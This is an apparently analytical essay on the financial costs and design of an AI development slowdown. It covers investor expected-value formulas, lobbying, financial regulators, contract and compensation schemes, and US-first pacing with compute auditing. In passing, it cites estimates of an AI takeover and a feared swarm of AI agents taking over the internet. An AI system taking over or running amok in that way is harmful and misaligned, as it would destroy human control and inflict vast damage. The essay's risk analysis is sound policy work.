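Let p be the chance that an owner loses everything without a delay, and q the chance with one. The delay lasts T years, and the owner values later profits less at a rate of r a year. If the profits arrive late but otherwise intact, the owner gains when:

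(1 − q) × e^(−rT) > 1 − p

At a rate of 10%, a one-year wait costs about 9.5% of the value of the shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. If p is 10%, the owner gains only if:

1 − q > 0.9 ÷ 0.905, so q < 0.5%

An owner whose wealth is all in AI would gain from the delay only if it removed about 95% of the danger. But few people have all their wealth in AI. If AI makes up a fifth of an owner's wealth and a disaster would destroy the rest as well, the wait costs only 1.9% of their total wealth. The delay then pays if it brings the chance of disaster below about 8.3%, which means removing less than a fifth of the danger.

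| Chance of disaster without a delay | Needed with a one-year delay, all wealth in AI | Needed with a one-year delay, a fifth in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | No reduction is enough | Below 3.2% |
| 10% | Below 0.5% | Below 8.3% |
| 25% | Below 17.1% | Below 23.5% |

The most surprising result is in the 5% row, where an owner with everything in AI would lose money from a year's delay even if it made AI perfectly safe, while an owner with a fifth of their wealth in AI could gain from a modest improvement in safety. On financial grounds alone, large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds should therefore be much more willing than founders to support a slowdown. Yet some founders asked for one first, which suggests that they think the danger is high or that they care about more than their shares. The formula leaves out such wider concerns, since it treats a person's death as no worse than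 the loss of a portfolio.

Some people think the danger is much greater. The AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, that racing at full speed brings a 75% chance of an AI takeover and careful regulation could reduce it to about 40%. If regulation meant a one-year delay, even an investor who owned only AI shares would expect to keep 54% of their value, compared with 25% under racing.

The calculation for a diversified owner leaves out the profits that better AI could bring to the other companies in the portfolio, which a slowdown would also postpone. If the delay reduced the value of the non-AI holdings by 1%, the danger would have to fall from 10% to about 7.5%, rather than 8.3%, for the owner to break even.

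Diversified owners also bear more of the damage from smaller accidents. In September, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). If such an attack cost companies $300 billion, a fund that owned 5% of each would lose $15 billion. The developer's own shareholders would lose much less unless courts made the developer pay.

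Owning a diversified portfolio doesn't give an investor the power to reduce the danger, though. Suppose a $1 million campaign for pacing reduces the chance of total loss by one in 100,000. A fund with $100 billion would gain $1 million on average, just enough to cover the campaign's cost, while a saver with $100,000 would gain $1. Small savers would need a pension fund, an asset manager or a government to act for them.

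Financial markets can't solve this problem. An investor who expects a catastrophe could bet against AI shares, but could collect only if the market survived it.

### How exposure becomes politics

Roughly 40% of the US stock market and a third of American wealth depend on AI, according to Axios. If those figures are right, a 30% fall in AI shares would take about 12% off the market and 10% off the country's wealth, even if no other shares fell. The New Republic reports that AI companies produced nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026.

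Governments also lose money when share prices fall, because they collect less tax on investors' gains and may have to put more into public pensions. If a $100 billion public pension fund had a third of its money in AI shares, a 30% fall in those shares would cost it $10 billion. Taxpayers or public employees might have to make up the loss, and they could reasonably ask why the government had supported a slowdown.

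By the delay formula, a one-year wait would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion company by about $143 billion. That is less than a third of the $500 billion fall in Anthropic's expected value between mid-August and late October 2026.

Amodei's call for a slowdown came during that fall in prices and may have contributed to it. Anthropic still found plenty of buyers in November, which suggests that investors can absorb a large loss. But a government might not want to announce a pause while prices were already falling, because frightened investors could sell everything connected with AI.

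Lobbying is also cheap compared with the money at stake. In August 2025, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry in American elections, with more than $100 million. If a one-year pause would cost shareholders $143 billion, spending $100 million to make a pause just a tenth of a percentage point less likely would be worthwhile for them.

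AI companies have also funded the other side of the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Politicians' public statements are just as divided. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backs the employees' request and calls for mandatory rules in his statement *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

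### Financial regulators at the edge of AI policy

The IMF fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, Yeni Şafak reports. Share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay their debts, and AI companies would not receive the revenue they have promised one another. A badly planned pause could cause all three. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have raised similar concerns about AI debt, but their warnings are about losses in the financial system and don't address how quickly models should be trained.

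In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, published a report that looked mainly at how banks and investors use AI. It warned that they might depend on too few suppliers, and that similar models might lead many of them to trade the same way at once. Britain wants the G20 to adopt its Manchester Compact. The Board reports to the G20, so its members could at least tell those governments what a slowdown would do to lenders.

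These institutions could influence AI policy without any authority over AI developers. A central bank can make banks hold more capital against risky loans, which would make data centres more expensive to finance. It can also run a stress test, in which banks estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. A test that assumed a year without new frontier models would show which lenders couldn't absorb their losses, and governments could deal with them before a pause.

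A central bank that worries about a crash has reason to oppose a sudden pause, but also to discourage heavy borrowing now. If developers and their suppliers owed less, they could more easily afford a later pause.

### Making a slowdown cheaper

Advance notice would help lenders and suppliers prepare, but it could also prompt developers to rush. A developer with six months' warning might finish its largest training run early, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies could stockpile training data for later use. Governments could avoid much of this by announcing the conditions for a pause instead of a date. For example, they might require a pause whenever evaluators find that a model can do certain dangerous work. Investors could then estimate the chance of a pause and adjust the price they pay to reflect it.

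Contracts could include the same conditions. If a pause began, the developer would postpone part of its rent, and the lease would run longer to make up for it. At an interest rate of 7%, postponing $10 billion for a year costs the landlord $700 million. If both sides think there is a 10% chance of such a pause, the developer could buy the right to postpone for about $70 million. Agreeing in advance on the rent owed during a pause would also settle a dispute that a landlord could otherwise use to block one.

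Governments could compensate investors for losses the contracts don't cover, but which losses they choose matters a great deal. Compensating the shareholders of one $1.5 trillion company for a year's lost value would cost about $143 billion, more than members would spend each year on Leicht's joint project. Paying the interest on postponed rent would cost far less and would protect the lenders most likely to spread the damage. Shareholders have a weaker claim, because Anthropic warned them at length before they bought. American courts also rarely make the government pay when a safety rule reduces a company's profits without taking its property.

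A promise of compensation could encourage the spending that makes a pause expensive. If governments agreed to cover every compute contract, developers and landlords would have less reason to sign cautious ones. Governments could limit this by covering only contracts signed before a fixed date.

Equal limits protect investors from losing customers to competitors, but they don't cost every developer the same. A developer with many customers can easily use 70% of its compute to serve them, while one with few would have to cut its prices sharply, rent out its chips or leave them idle. Google could also pay for its data centres with advertising revenue, while Anthropic earns nearly all its money from AI. Because of antitrust law, the government would have to impose or approve the limits.

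### Starting in one country

The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could begin alone and seek an international agreement later. It thinks the government could require pacing almost immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Its four options start with the simplest:

- a temporary pause, in which developers spend all their compute on outside customers
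- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research
- a rule that developers may use only AI models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company

The government would choose either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule, not both. The limit on risk would come last because it takes the most preparation. In the project's example, each company could run a 1% chance of existential disaster a month. That sounds small, but if three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the combined chance would be:

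1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

It is roughly the 40% that the project supposes careful regulation could achieve. It shows how much danger would remain in a slowdown the project considers well worth its cost.

A slowdown that began in the United States would avoid years of negotiation, and the American models available for Chinese developers to copy would be less capable. Even so, the project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped completely. American investors would therefore face a fairly short delay, followed by either an agreement with China or renewed competition against a stronger rival. Renewed competition would be worse for them, since they would have lost time and some of their lead.

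An international agreement could last for years, but it would need stronger checks than a domestic one. Within the United States, the project thinks auditors with the same access as employees could confirm how a company used its chips. Paying 200 auditors $500,000 each would cost only $100 million a year, 0.25% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. Companies might worry more about auditors seeing their secrets than about the expense. Auditors would not be enough for an agreement between governments. Data centres might also need hardware that shows whether chips are serving customers or training a model, and each side would have to look for data centres that the other had hidden.

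Investors have good reason to help pay for this equipment. The project warns that if countries agreed to a pause before the equipment existed, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips, because nobody could prove what the chips were doing. A three-month shutdown would cost the developer in the earlier example up to $22.5 billion in revenue. If such a shutdown had a 10% chance of happening, equipment that let the developer keep serving customers would be worth up to $2.25 billion.

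Keeping chips in use during a pause would do more to protect investors than to improve safety. If suppliers kept building through a long pause, developers would end it with far more compute than they started with, and could improve their models very quickly if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for that situation, meaning that the chips would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed. A government might find this threat reassuring, but a lender whose loan depends on those chips would probably reject the arrangement or ask the government to guarantee the debt.
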